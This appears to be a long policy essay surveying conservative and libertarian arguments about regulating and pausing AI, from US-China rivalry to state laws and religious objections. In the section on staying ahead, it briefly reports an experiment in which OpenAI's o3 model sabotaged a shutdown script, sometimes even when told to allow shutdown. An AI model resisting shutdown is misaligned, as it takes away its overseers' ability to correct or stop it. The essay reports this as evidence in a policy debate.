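Few Americans on any side of the debate would dispute that an AI order run by the Chinese Communist Party would be worse than one run by the United States. But this comparison leaves out the outcome feared by people who worry about loss of control, in which nobody controls the AI. In that case, it would hardly matter which country had built it.

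### *The Perils of Pausing AI*

*The Perils of Pausing AI* (2026), a column by Mike Watson in the Washington Free Beacon, a conservative news site, gives a compact version of the case. It appeared on August 15, 2026, four weeks before Amodei called for a slowdown. Watson says that AI "carries immense risks" and that its critics "have identified important problems", but he argues that their remedies won't work.

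Watson argues against two of these remedies. Sebastian Mallaby, a biographer of Demis Hassabis, had called in *Foreign Affairs* for an AI version of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) and for joint safety principles with China. Under the 1968 treaty, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and in return get access to civilian nuclear technology. The other is a bill from Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a Democratic congresswoman from New York. Watson says it would outlaw the construction of more AI computing power in the United States, along with related exports. This would pause the building of data centres, but companies could keep training models in the ones they have.

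Watson cites the record of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty against Mallaby. Five recognised states had nuclear weapons when countries ratified the treaty, and four more have acquired them since. He expects others to follow, because most South Koreans want their country to have its own nuclear weapons and Japanese politicians now discuss the subject openly.

Watson's count makes the treaty's record look a little worse than it is. Historians generally think Israel had a weapon by about 1967, before the treaty existed, and Israel, India and Pakistan never joined. Only North Korea joined and then built a bomb. The record still partly supports Watson, because several of the countries that most wanted the weapon stayed out of the treaty.

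Watson thinks that most of the restraint people credit to the treaty came from American power. American allies held off building nuclear weapons because they believed the United States would defend them. Israel went ahead when American support was uncertain, and South Korea and Japan are reconsidering for the same reason. North Korea and Pakistan built nuclear weapons despite the treaty.

He argues that Washington can't offer a similar guarantee for AI. Cyberattacks happen all the time, and "no sane leader" would give up advanced defensive tools in the hope that someone else would punish an attacker. This is a good objection to Mallaby's comparison, but it has less force against an agreement between Washington and Beijing alone, because China never gave up anything in return for American protection. The US-Soviet arms treaties are closer precedents for such an agreement.

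Watson also thinks advocates of a pause are too late. Mallaby had warned that smaller labs could build automated hacking systems on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and he hoped talks with China would prevent this. Watson replies that Chinese hackers have already used such a system against Taiwanese government websites. A leader of the Israeli company that discovered the attack said every government should assume it is permanently under cyberattack.

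Watson therefore considers the Sanders bill even more misguided than the treaty. He thinks the left would let other countries overtake America's leading companies when it should be helping Americans find and fix their own vulnerabilities first. He concludes that "unilateral disarmament does not work, especially for a country already under attack."

Watson's best point is about cyber defence. A pause would leave defenders with their existing tools, but attackers who kept getting better models would gradually get past those defences. That is a strong reason not to stop alone. A mutual halt would hold back the best-equipped attackers too, and might give defenders time to repair software before the next jump in hacking ability. It would do little about criminals who already have open-weight models on their own machines. Watson says little about the export ban he mentions. If the bill stopped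 American companies from selling AI hardware abroad, it would slow some of the countries he expects to pull ahead.

### Peace through strength

Conservatives were making arguments like these long before AI. "Peace through strength", a slogan associated with Reagan, means that rivals behave when they expect to lose a fight. Many conservatives cite the 1980s as proof. NATO began deploying new American missiles in Europe in 1983, despite large protests, and four years later the Soviet Union agreed to a treaty that scrapped that whole class of missiles on both sides. On this reading, Moscow gave way because the West had something to trade, and America would give up its bargaining chip if it slowed down before any talks with Beijing. But Reagan did sign a treaty, so the example supports the case against slowing down first more than it supports a case against making a deal.

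Dodge and Hochberg would also distrust the deal. They believe Beijing wants AI arms control for two reasons. American courts would make American companies obey a treaty, while the Communist Party would ensure that Chinese companies did not. China is also behind, so it would gain if everyone else slowed down while it sped up. This would explain why a trailing country would welcome a halt, but only if China could cheat undetected.

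Dodge and Hochberg think it could. They argue that the same model can write a legal brief and draft a phishing campaign, and an inspector would see no difference. That is true of how people use a model, but checking a limit on training would be different, because training takes large numbers of chips and a great deal of electricity. They deny that inspectors could monitor those either, yet they want Washington to police the same chips through strict export controls.

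They also argue from history that Germany broke the Treaty of Versailles between the wars and that the Soviet Union had an "extremely poor" record of keeping its agreements, while American institutions ruled out cheating in return. They cite the strategist Colin Gray's argument that adversaries this far apart can never agree on limits that matter. Versailles is an odd example for a paper that stresses verification, since they say the other parties knew about the German violations but lacked the will to respond. It points to a separate danger, that a democracy might detect cheating and do nothing.

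### Safety through the lead

Many hawks also believe that the leading country is the safest because it has the best defences, can set standards for others, and has room for caution that a country in second place lacks. Dodge and Hochberg conclude that the only plausible way to stay ahead is "going as quickly as possible" while denying China the chips and tools it needs.

Dodge and Hochberg reach that conclusion even though they take loss of control seriously. They describe an experiment in which Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, tested whether models would let people switch them off. OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged the shutdown script in 79 of 100 runs. When the researchers explicitly told it to allow the shutdown, it still got around the script in 7 of 100. Dodge and Hochberg say that such systems are developing, in layman's terms, "a mind of their own", and that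 "the best counter for a sophisticated AI is a better one". But if the better AI also resists shutdown, building it faster makes the problem worse.

Waller agrees that AI could easily get out of control, and he calls licensing and government preclearance normal precautions for normal times. But he thinks "those normal times are gone", because every American delay helps Xi. That extends the argument from the pace of development to almost any safety rule, which is much further than the premises support. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, argues in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* that safety rules would affect the race so little that it is unclear which side they would help. The legal scholar Gilad Abiri goes further in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025). He calls the belief that a country can gain security by dismantling oversight the "Regulation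 Sacrifice", and he thinks a race without guardrails leaves everyone in more danger.

Amodei also values the lead over China, but he would give up part of it for safety work. If Washington never lets companies do that, the lead protects the country from China but not from the risks posed by its own AI models.

The strategy of denying China what it needs also depends on allies, because American companies don't control every chokepoint. But Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) reported in June that Trump's tariffs had spooked Canada and Europe and slowed talk of a united front against China.

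Peter Laffin of the Washington Examiner is gloomier than Babin, who expects victory to bring prosperity, and Waller, who expects it to bring security. In *America couldn't govern AI if it wanted to* (October 9, 2026), he argues that regulating AI requires a shared morality that Americans no longer have. He thinks the realistic course is to beat China and "pray that catastrophes are small."

Americans may not need to agree on what AI ought to value in order to regulate it, though Laffin is probably right that they couldn't. In *Senator Wicker Helping Maintain America's AI Edge*, Roger Wicker, a Republican senator from Mississippi, warns that China will win the race if America doesn't. He also praises a law Congress passed against pornographic deepfakes, which people with very different morals agreed on. A rule requiring labs to test whether their models help with bioweapons would arguably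 need no deeper consensus.

### Who wants to stop alone?

The main reply to these arguments is that most people who want a pause want China to pause too. In Alexander's dialogue, the supporter of a bilateral pause offers his opponent better objections than the one about stopping alone. He says that China might refuse to sign, or might sign and cheat, and that a pause might mean losing too many benefits. He has an answer to each objection, such as agreeing in advance on red lines that would start a pause and green lines that would end it, but he admits that the objections are reasonable.

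In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander also quotes David Krueger, the keynote speaker at a round of protests for a pause. In the sequence Krueger describes, company leaders first agree to a conditional pause, then the United States and China do, and then other countries join. Krueger points out that America would not pause by itself at any step. Alexander challenges anyone who attacks a unilateral pause to say who is proposing one.

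The challenge applies to some hawks. A line above Thiessen's column warned that a "nuclear-style freeze" on AI would hand the advantage to Beijing, although the nuclear freeze of the 1980s would have bound both sides. Trump is a clearer case. He has said that a "sick conspiracy" against AI and data centres only helps China, as Weiss (2026) reports in *Trump*, but a town that turns down a data centre isn't proposing to disarm the country.

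Other hawks know the difference between a unilateral halt and a mutual one, and oppose both. Dodge and Hochberg wrote their whole paper against a mutual halt. Noah Rothman of National Review, in *Why AI Doomers Look to the Nuclear Freeze Movement* (2026), mocks campaigners for taking the freeze as their model. The magazine's summary of his piece repeats the columnist Charles Krauthammer's verdict that the freeze was "an idea of unmatched strategic vacuity". To answer these writers, supporters of a pause have to show that a deal could work, not just that it would be mutual.

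Some people accept most of the premises and still want a deal. Mark Beall told a House committee in June 2025 that America should out-compete China commercially and militarily. But he thought the race to superintelligence "cannot be won – only survived", and he was open to a narrow agreement with Beijing if each side could verify it (Beall, 2025). Rob Maness, a conservative columnist who uses the title of colonel, draws the opposite lesson to Watson's. In *Nuclear Weapons Policy Taught Us How to Control Existential Technology* (2026), he says he thinks the nuclear record offers methods that would work on AI.

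The hawks reply that intentions don't change what a law does. Congress can bind American companies but not Chinese ones. Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez say their bill would "stop a global race", but on the day it took effect it would stop construction only in the United States. If they hope China would then follow, they are asking America to move first, which is what the hawks mean by "unilateral".

That is a fair reading of any bill that takes effect whatever China does, at least as far as domestic construction is concerned. Sponsors could avoid the charge by adding a condition, as the freeze campaigners did in 1983. For example, the pause could start only once Beijing had accepted the same limits, with inspections.

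Alexander's claim that "almost nobody" wants to pause alone also has exceptions. Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, defends the idea in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026), a reply to a post by Alexander opposing such pauses. Irving would have one frontier lab announce that it had stopped training more capable models and move its staff to safety work and products. If other developers didn't follow, the lab would resume training. He doubts that it is easier to get companies to promise to pause if others do, because they would have to act on ambiguous evidence about what their rivals were doing.

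Irving's exit clause limits the damage if nobody follows and would address many of the hawks' worries. But it wouldn't satisfy someone who agrees with Brose that a lost lead is never regained, since even a short trial might be too long.

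## The free-market case against new AI rules

Some opponents of AI rules would object to them even if China had no AI industry. Many work at think tanks such as the libertarian Cato Institute and the R Street Institute, which favours small government. They think legislators regulate new technology too early and with too little knowledge of it, and that the largest companies end up shaping the rules. They would rely on the courts and existing laws to deal with most of the harm AI does.

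### What lawmakers can know

*Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) gives the fullest version of the argument. Gregory Dickinson, a law professor at the University of Nebraska, starts from the economist Friedrich Hayek's argument that the knowledge a society runs on is scattered among millions of people and that no central authority can collect it. To write good rules for self-driving cars, legislators would have to understand the sensors and also know how much risk people in each town will accept for convenience. People often don't know that about themselves until they have to choose.

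Dickinson points out that scientists have studied moderate drinking for at least a century and still disagree about whether it is bad for you, so he sees little hope of writing wise laws about generative AI today. A legislature that guesses wrong forces everyone to follow its mistake, and statutes are hard to repeal.

Scott Kupor of Trump's AI task force, who also distrusts fixed rules, told Curi that he would begin by asking energy, manufacturing, security and financial companies what they need. Hayek would probably have approved of at least that step. Kupor also said that different agencies might end up regulating AI in their own fields. The International Center for Law & Economics' *ICLE Comments to OSTP on AI Regulatory Reform* adds that waiting has "option value", because a government that waits can gather evidence before it imposes costs it can't reverse.

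I think this argument works well against detailed rules for how millions of people may use AI. It is weaker against rules for frontier models, because a handful of companies hold most of the relevant facts and a law can require them to share those facts. The European Union's AI Act requires the makers of the most capable models to report serious incidents. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* defends this requirement as a way for regulators to learn about dangers they would otherwise miss.

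Keeping options open can also be a reason to act early, since some accidents are as hard to reverse as any regulation. The same institute argues in *LawAI Partners With CSIS Wadhwani AI Center* that anyone who thinks AI could transform the world should make "radical efforts to preserve optionality".

### Laws that already apply

Free-market writers argue that existing laws already apply to AI. Dickinson gives the example of a website that tricks customers with a fake countdown timer. The Federal Trade Commission Act of 1914 bans deceptive business practices, whatever technology a company uses, and the government doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive.

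R Street's Adam Thierer made the same point to a House subcommittee in *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on “AI at a Crossroads”* (2025). He quoted the Massachusetts attorney general's office, which said the state's consumer-protection, anti-discrimination and data-security laws apply to AI "just as they would in any other context". The International Center for Law & Economics adds negligence and product liability, under which courts can make a developer pay for physical or economic harm. Frazier (2026), in *Blocking AI’s Information Explosion Hurts Everyone*, objects that special bans on AI focus on the method rather than the harm.

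Even some supporters of the free-market case see gaps in existing law. FREOPP, a free-market think tank, says that fraud and defamation laws still apply when someone uses AI, but it concedes that victims of sexual deepfakes had no straightforward remedy under the common law. It supports the narrow federal law that now requires platforms to remove such images.

Lawsuits work well for harms that are common and fairly small, because judges see many cases and the defendant can usually pay. If the damages from a catastrophe exceeded everything the developer owned, the threat of a lawsuit would deter it too little. A court would also award damages only after the catastrophe had happened.

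### Rules that suit large companies

The conservative columnist Star Parker shares David Sacks's suspicion of regulatory capture. She admits she is far from understanding AI, but says in The Patriot Post's *GOP Attempts to Slow Pace of AI and Data Center Overreaction* (2026) that she has worked in Washington long enough to be suspicious "when industry giants come begging for government regulations." She cites Will Thibeau, a former Palantir executive, who thinks such rules would leave Anthropic and OpenAI with a "duopoly".

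Dickinson explains how this could happen without bribery. A new rule may be worth a fortune to one company and almost nothing to each voter, so the company works harder to shape it. Officials who lack technical knowledge ask the industry for help, and large companies recommend the practices they already follow. He points to OpenAI's March 2025 letter to the White House, in which OpenAI called DeepSeek, a Chinese competitor, "state-controlled" and recommended banning its models.

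Trump's own testing scheme gives Parker some support. Fortune (2026) reported in August that officials went over a draft of their unpublished framework with Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies. Stan (2026) writes in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that officials largely left out open-source developers.

But large companies oppose some rules. OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed SB 1047, a strict California safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. Anthropic endorsed the milder law that followed, SB 53, but that law's heaviest duties fall only on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so they burden Anthropic and spare start-ups. Parker's suspicion is a good reason to check whom a rule covers, but it is not enough to conclude that a particular rule is bad.

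### Fifty state codes

State legislators proposed more than 1,200 AI laws in 2025 and passed over 180, according to the R Street Institute. Thierer told the House that the states disagree even about what "artificial intelligence" or "high risk" means, so a company that sells nationwide must work out which definitions apply to it. A large company can hire lawyers to do this, but a small one may stay out of some states.

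He quoted three Democratic governors who shared the worry. One, Jared Polis of Colorado, asked Congress to override his own state's AI law. Another, Kathy Hochul of New York, said that differing state rules were not "a model for inspiring innovation", though she signed a frontier-model law three months later.

Thierer also complains that California and New York could dictate policy to the whole country, because companies will follow the strictest large state everywhere. That is a fair complaint about democracy, since voters in Ohio don't elect California's legislature. But it is hard to reconcile with the fear of fifty different codes, because companies that all follow California have one code. New York modelled the final version of its frontier law on California's. Differing state laws are a more serious problem for companies that build products on top of frontier models, such as hiring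 tools and chatbots. In R Street Institute's *What the Midterms Mean for Technology and AI* (2026), Thierer expects the new Congress to investigate more than it legislates, leaving the states to add rules on chatbots, pricing software and robots.

He proposes preempting state laws and giving federal standards bodies more money and authority to oversee the safety of frontier models. He is also open to federal transparency requirements and "tailored liability rules". Juan Londoño, a technology analyst at Cato, takes a similar position in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (2026). He thinks a federal framework could help consumers and industry if it replaces the state laws.

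### When the White House picks the customers

Free-market writers disagree with the national-security hawks most clearly over what Trump's officials did in the summer of 2026. Kristian Stout of the International Center for Law & Economics welcomed the rejection of licensing in Trump's June order on voluntary testing. But in *White House AI Order Gets Security Right* (2026), he warned that classified tests could still become gatekeeping that favours established companies and gives future administrations too much leverage.

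The ban on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 followed ten days later. It covered all foreign nationals, including those who worked for Anthropic. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026) reports that the company may have had as little as ninety minutes to comply. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone. Researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic replied that other public models could do the same things, and more than a hundred cybersecurity leaders agreed in an open letter. An unnamed White House official called the order "a last resort after begging them for hours".

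Kevin Frazier, who also writes for Cato, objected the next day. In *Trump Administration Veers from the Rule of Law* (2026), he argues that people should be able to learn the rules before they act, and that officials should use only powers they clearly have. The public heard about the order from Anthropic, no lab had expected it, and lawyers doubt that export law was meant for AI models. Frazier adds that other labs also offered models with advanced hacking abilities, so by their own reasoning officials should have written to those labs too.

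Two weeks later, OpenAI delayed the public release of GPT-5.6 at the White House's request and first gave the model to a small group of customers the government had approved, as *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them* reports. Sam Altman did not object to safety testing, but according to teiss he said, "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers."

Londoño thinks this is worse than the "FDA for AI" that libertarians dread, an agency that would approve models as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. He dislikes that idea too, but he points out in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI* (2026) that an agency created by Congress would have to publish its reasons and hear appeals, whereas Anthropic had to negotiate in private.

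The Atlantic Council's proposals largely address an objection a hawk could raise, that officials who believe a model can break into banks shouldn't wait for a hearing. Officials could still act at once, but they would have to put their evidence of harm in writing and show it to Congress within 48 hours. An emergency order would lapse after thirty days unless they renewed it with new evidence.

The Center for American Progress, a centre-left think tank, shares this objection and also describes the process as de facto licensing. R Street is similarly sceptical of other national-security measures, such as the administration's ban on new foreign-made internet routers, which it considers disruptive and poorly connected to any security purpose.

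These events pushed some libertarians towards legislation. In May, Londoño argued in the Washington Examiner that the government should keep relying on voluntary guidelines and tests (*If the administration panics at every AI advance*, 2026). By July he was calling on Congress to write a law limiting what officials could do. After the midterms, he suggested in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (2026) that Trump's veto would help, because only a fairly light law could survive it.

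### What AI rules have cost so far

Supporters of light regulation often say that rules will make America lose its lead. The best-documented delays of 2026 came from Washington's improvised interventions, not from a statute. Fable 5 was unavailable for nineteen days. OpenAI held back GPT-5.6 but hoped to offer it to everyone within weeks. The economist Tyler Cowen, who sits on an Anthropic advisory board, warned that the Fable order "could cripple AI progress", but Anthropic was selling the model again by July 1.

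A company could lose a month of sales and user feedback during the federal review, which can take up to 30 days. But it can still use the model internally and train the next one during that time, so its research need not fall a month behind.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, covers developers that use more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model. The largest must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and report serious safety incidents, usually within 15 days, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, is similar but allows only 72 hours for reports. Neither law builds in a delay, because neither makes companies wait for approval. Compliance costs money, but California's law is too new for a good before-and-after study, and New York's hasn't started.

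Most of the large cost figures in this debate are forecasts by people with a stake in the result. Crenshaw, of the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, describes an estimate of what it would cost to extend rules like Colorado's to the whole country. Colorado's legislators had postponed that law, partly because of its costs, so it is a poor guide to what fifty states would do. ACT (2025), a trade group for app developers, wants Congress to override state laws but concedes that their full financial impact "remains unclear". *When it Comes to AI Policy, Congress Shouldn’t Cut States off*, an essay on the New York State Senate's website, accuses Thierer and Frazier of exaggerating the cost of rules and playing down the cost of having none.

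A pause on development would be far more expensive than a reporting rule. In R Street Institute's *The Sanders-Casar “Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act” is AI Authoritarianism* (2026), Thierer and Nicholas Thielman cite a projection that companies will spend $10.3 trillion on AI infrastructure between 2025 and 2032. They also accuse Bernie Sanders of contradicting himself, because he wants to fund public programmes from AI profits while restricting the companies that earn them. Sanders could reply that safety is worth some lost profit, but that would leave less money for those programmes.

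### The European comparison

Thierer says that heavy regulation "devastated the European digital economy". O'Bagy, writing for the industry group TechNet, claims that no European company rivals America's. One exception is ASML, the Dutch company whose machines chipmakers need to produce the most advanced AI chips, but the United States is clearly far ahead in software and AI.

The AI Act can't have caused that gap, because America was ahead long before the Act came into force in August 2024. The Act also applies to American companies that sell in Europe, so it doesn't single out European labs. Europe's smaller pool of venture capital and its many national markets probably matter more.

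Older European rules provide better evidence. Dickinson cites economists' research on the GDPR, the privacy law that Europe began to enforce in 2018. Rebecca Janßen and colleagues found that about a third of the apps in Google's store disappeared after it took effect and that half as many new apps arrived. These are large, measured losses. But the GDPR covers almost any business that handles Europeans' personal data, down to a one-person app developer, while SB 53 covers a handful of companies. The finding is therefore a stronger argument against rules for all users of AI than against rules for frontier labs.

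The best-known estimate of the AI Act's cost comes from the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank with ties to the technology industry, which predicted in 2021 that the Act would cost Europe €31 billion over five years. Researchers who had worked on the European Commission's cost study replied that this was greatly exaggerated.

In July 2025 the heads of more than forty European companies, including Airbus and the AI lab Mistral, asked for a two-year pause in applying key parts of the Act. That November the Commission proposed delaying the rules for "high-risk" uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, from August 2026 to as late as December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. It said the technical standards companies needed were not ready. Digital-rights groups called the plan a rollback of people's protections. The delay is some evidence for Dickinson's view that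 legislators write rules before they know enough. But the main duties on makers of frontier models had already taken effect in August 2025, and the proposal left them largely in place.

### China's own rules

China regulates AI too, and in one respect more strictly than the United States. Since August 2023, a company offering the Chinese public a chatbot that could influence opinion has had to pass a security assessment and register its algorithm with the government. The chatbot's output must uphold "core socialist values". By March 2025, regulators had registered 346 generative AI services. Since September 2025, companies have also had to label AI-generated text, images, audio and video.

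Much of China's review of AI before release is censorship, and American safety advocates don't want to copy it. The rules also exempt models that a company develops for research and doesn't offer to the public, so Chinese labs can train without waiting for approval. But China has closed much of the gap with America while making companies seek approval before they launch, which counts against the claim that a country requiring any review before release must lose the race. A free-market economist could still argue that Chinese labs would have done even better without the censors.

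### An accident could bring harsher rules

Londoño warned in May that officials who panic at each advance will impose even harsher rules when more powerful models arrive. Supporters of light regulation share this fear but argue that if governments overreact to accidents, an industry that wants to stay free should accept modest rules that make accidents less likely. The usual example is nuclear power. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 killed nobody, but regulators stopped issuing new operating licences for about a year and then added many costly requirements.

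The Fable 5 episode partly supports this reply. Washington had no settled procedure for dealing with a flawed model, and the order it improvised took the product away from everyone. But the episode also shows the limits of light rules. According to Londoño, Anthropic said government officials had helped test the model and assured the company that it was safe. Amazon's researchers found the flaw anyway. Testing will sometimes miss flaws, which is a reason for Congress to decide in advance what officials may do when that happens.

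## Conservatives who want AI restrained

While free-market writers mostly distrust the officials who would enforce AI rules, other conservatives distrust the AI companies more and want the government to restrain them. These conservatives include populists, pastors and traditionalist writers who worry about what AI will do to jobs, marriage and childhood, and some also think it could kill everyone.

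### Power, work and children

Amy Kremer of Humans First helped organise the rally near the White House on January 6, 2021. The big social networks suspended Trump soon afterwards. The Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026) quotes her complaint that "the same Big Tech billionaires who deplatformed President Trump" now want a free hand to develop dangerous AI. Conservatives' children might soon have AI tutors whose answers are controlled by the companies that once decided what conservatives could post.

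That worry doesn't depend on superhuman AI, since a popular chatbot could influence millions of children today. But it doesn't settle what the government should do. The columnist Star Parker also distrusts the AI companies, and concludes that Washington should refuse the regulations they ask for. The *America First AI Agenda*, from the pro-Trump think tank America First Policy Institute, accuses Silicon Valley of spreading anti-conservative bias and showing pornography to children. Yet the institute wants America to lead the world in developing AI.

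Kremer told the Examiner that she got involved because of stories about chatbots manipulating children and helping adults kill themselves. She calls her agenda "family-first". The Standard's *As Trump cheerleads for AI some in MAGA world fret* reports her saying that a ham sandwich from a New York street corner faces more regulations than AI. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October 2026, alleging that ChatGPT harms minors.

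Stephen Bannon has warned his audience for more than a year that AI could devastate employment. Many on the left share this fear, but they often propose replacing lost wages with public money. Many conservatives see living on public money as part of the harm, because they think work gives people dignity and holds families together.

### The religious case

Pope Leo XIV, the first American pope, took his name partly from Leo XIII, who wrote about the rights of industrial workers in 1891. Days after his election in May 2025, he told the cardinals that AI posed "new challenges for the defense of human dignity, justice, and labor". In January 2025, under Pope Francis, the Vatican note *Antiqua et Nova* warned that people might turn to AI for the fulfilment they should seek in God, and it called putting a human artefact in God's place idolatry.

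Neither text treats the technology itself as evil. In November 2025 Pope Leo told a gathering of AI developers that innovation could be a way to take part in "the divine act of creation". He asked them to use moral judgement in what they built, which is a much smaller request than a pause. The investor Marc Andreessen, a leading figure of the tech right, mocked the message online and then deleted his post.

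Religious conservatives in America have made a more specific proposal. In May 2026 more than 60 Trump allies wrote to the president asking him to have the government test and approve the most powerful models before release. Gizmodo's *Steve Bannon Petitions Trump to Review New AI Models Before Their Release* notes that many of them were pastors. The Decoder's *MAGA-aligned groups want government oversight of frontier AI models* lists another signatory, Michael Toscano of the conservative Institute for Family Studies.

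### "Don't immanentize the eschaton!"

During the Cold War, National Review sold buttons with this slogan, which its editors adapted from the philosopher Eric Voegelin. The eschaton is the end of history, when God puts the world right. To "immanentize" it is to try to build heaven on earth by political means. Conservatives blamed such attempts for the horrors of communism.

Owen Yingling, a student at the University of Chicago, applied the slogan to AI in a 2025 essay for Compact, a magazine that publishes critics of liberalism from right and left. He thinks part of the tech right has its own utopia. Sam Altman has promised a "magic intelligence in the sky". The computer scientist Rich Sutton told a conference in 2023 that people should embrace AI succeeding humanity, and Larry Page, the former head of Google, has called it the next stage of evolution.

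Yingling contrasts them with Russell Kirk, who warned conservatives about the "cult of Progress", and the philosopher Michael Oakeshott, who preferred "present laughter to utopian bliss". Yingling wrote before the Senate rejected the ten-year ban on state AI laws, and he thought Republicans were helping people who openly wanted to replace mankind.

Yingling's argument works well against Sutton and Page but less well against most Republicans who favor fast development, because they want jobs, profits and better weapons. Brian Babin, the House science committee chairman, doesn't expect AI to end history. Yingling could answer that motives matter little if the companies succeed, but he would then need evidence, which Kirk and Oakeshott can't supply, that the companies can build such an AI and that it would escape control.

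A conservative could also apply the argument to a worldwide ban, because enforcing one would be another grand project and might need a great deal of surveillance. Patrick Dugan, an AI researcher who wants a treaty with China, acknowledges this worry in the Daily Caller News Foundation's *Republicans Need To Get A Superior AI Strategy — Fast*. He cites Dean Ball, who helped write Trump's AI Action Plan and has questioned how authoritarian a world with a pause treaty would have to be.

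Yingling avoids this problem because, despite his apocalyptic language, he proposed a small remedy that would not have slowed any lab down. He asked Congress to shorten the ban on state laws from ten years to two, so that lawmakers would have to keep up with the technology. He pointed out that Republicans have often accepted narrow rules for new technology. A Republican Congress passed a law on children's online privacy in the 1990s, and George W. Bush signed one against genetic discrimination in 2008. Yingling also thought Republicans could keep America's lead in AI.

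### Geoffrey Miller's talk

Geoffrey Miller, a psychology professor and self-described conservative, wants to stop the AI labs altogether. In September 2025 he spoke at the National Conservatism conference in Washington, which drew about 1,200 people, including senators and senior officials. He argued that artificial superintelligence (AI vastly smarter than all humans combined) would ruin five things conservatives care about: survival, education, work, marriage and religion. He published the text as *My talk on AI risks at the National Conservatism conference last week* (2025).

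He puts the chance that superintelligence would soon wipe out humanity at well over half. But he has found that audiences are "weirdly unconcerned" about extinction, so he spends most of the talk on what would happen if people survived.

Miller compares AI systems to immigrants who take jobs, never assimilate and multiply much faster than people. He rejects economists' expectation that new jobs will replace the old ones, arguing that an AI able to learn anything would learn the new jobs first. He thinks everyone would then live on welfare funded by the AI companies, which he estimates would cost $20 trillion a year, and he doubts the companies would pay forever. In his words, "every child would, economically, become a ward of the state." He also thinks young people used to a perfect artificial partner would not want to marry a human. He says developers who don't believe in God are trying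 to build a "sand-god" out of silicon.

His reply to the economists is good if AI can do every job as well and as cheaply as a person. His account of expert opinion is less reliable. He says almost everyone in AI understands that building superintelligence is Russian roulette, but prominent people in the field, including Jensen Huang of Nvidia, disagree.

Some of Miller's best examples also come from AI that already exists. His students cheat with chatbots, so he has gone back to pencil-and-paper exams. Companies sell artificial girlfriends. A ban on superintelligence would solve neither problem. Miller doesn't object to all AI, and he advises a company that uses narrow AI to match people who want to marry.

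Miller wants to shut down all superintelligence development worldwide through regulation and treaties. He also wants the public to treat its developers as evil, as "traitors to our nation, apostates to our faith". He posted the talk on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, where Kaj Sotala, a longtime member, objected. Sotala liked the idea of winning over conservatives in their own terms, but he thought the talk demonised people who build AI, "including much of the AI safety community itself". He expected the talk to make conservatives ignore the people who have done the most work on the problem.

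Miller replied that moral stigma was "the main lever of social power that we have", and that technical safety work often serves to make companies look responsible. Stigma has changed other industries, including tobacco. But a year later, some of the most useful support for a slowdown came from inside the labs. Nicastro (2026), in *Will Conservatives Constrain the Machines?*, counts nearly 1,400 employees of frontier AI companies who backed a slowdown after Dario Amodei's essay. A movement that had already called these employees traitors would find it hard to work with them.

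### Humans First

Humans First, the group behind the May letter, was not originally conservative. The Examiner traces it to a project of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, with early money from Open Philanthropy. In March 2026 it gathered dozens of New Yorkers in a church hall. One of the organisers was known for his work in the Sunrise Movement, a left-wing climate group, and Joe Allen, an associate of Bannon's, represented the Trump movement. A month later the group rebranded itself as "grassroots conservatives" under Kremer's leadership. She said that combining left and right had been a great idea in theory, but that the two sides worked too differently.

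Critics on the right call the group "astroturf", a fake grassroots movement. Jordan Schachtel makes this case in *Astroturf and EA Dollars*, an article for his newsletter, the Dossier. He thinks effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good with their money and who fund much AI safety work, needed a conservative front because Republicans distrust them. "You cannot change the ideology of an authentic movement," he wrote, "but you can change the wrapper on a product."

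Kremer replied that Dustin Moskovitz, Open Philanthropy's main donor, had not given the Center for AI Safety any money for several years, and that Humans First had separated from the center before she joined. The group's origins show that people outside the conservative movement wanted a conservative voice on AI, but not that Kremer is insincere. Bannon was warning about AI long before the rebranding.

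There is less evidence of the group's influence in Washington. Axios' *60+ MAGA allies tell Trump to vet AI before release* (2026) reports that the May letter compared AI to nuclear systems and aviation, and that Bannon said "we must have mandatory testing and government approval". Two weeks later Trump signed his order on voluntary testing instead. By August, sources familiar with the administration said that nobody in the group had any access to the White House, according to Axios' *AI scrambles the political map* (2026). Chris Barron, the group's spokesman, said he was confident that Trump would come to understand "what the base of his party wants."

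Outside Washington, the group campaigns mostly against data centres. In September it joined the midterm campaign with a bus tour through closely fought states. Talcott (2026), in *Sitting RNC member breaks with Trump on data centers*, expected the tour to cause trouble for Republican candidates in tight races.

### Hawley's bill and the defenders of state laws

Josh Hawley has done more than any other Republican senator to turn these worries into bills. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that he and Richard Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders in September 2026 to hold a vote on their AI legislation. Of the several bills they have written together, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which they introduced in September 2025, deals most directly with frontier models.

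That bill would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy for models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, the threshold California also uses. Officials would look for risks such as loss of control and use by foreign adversaries. A developer that released a model without taking part would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. The department would also have to propose permanent rules to Congress, along with options for preventing or managing superintelligence. Those options could include nationalisation, which is unusual for a bill sponsored by a Republican senator.

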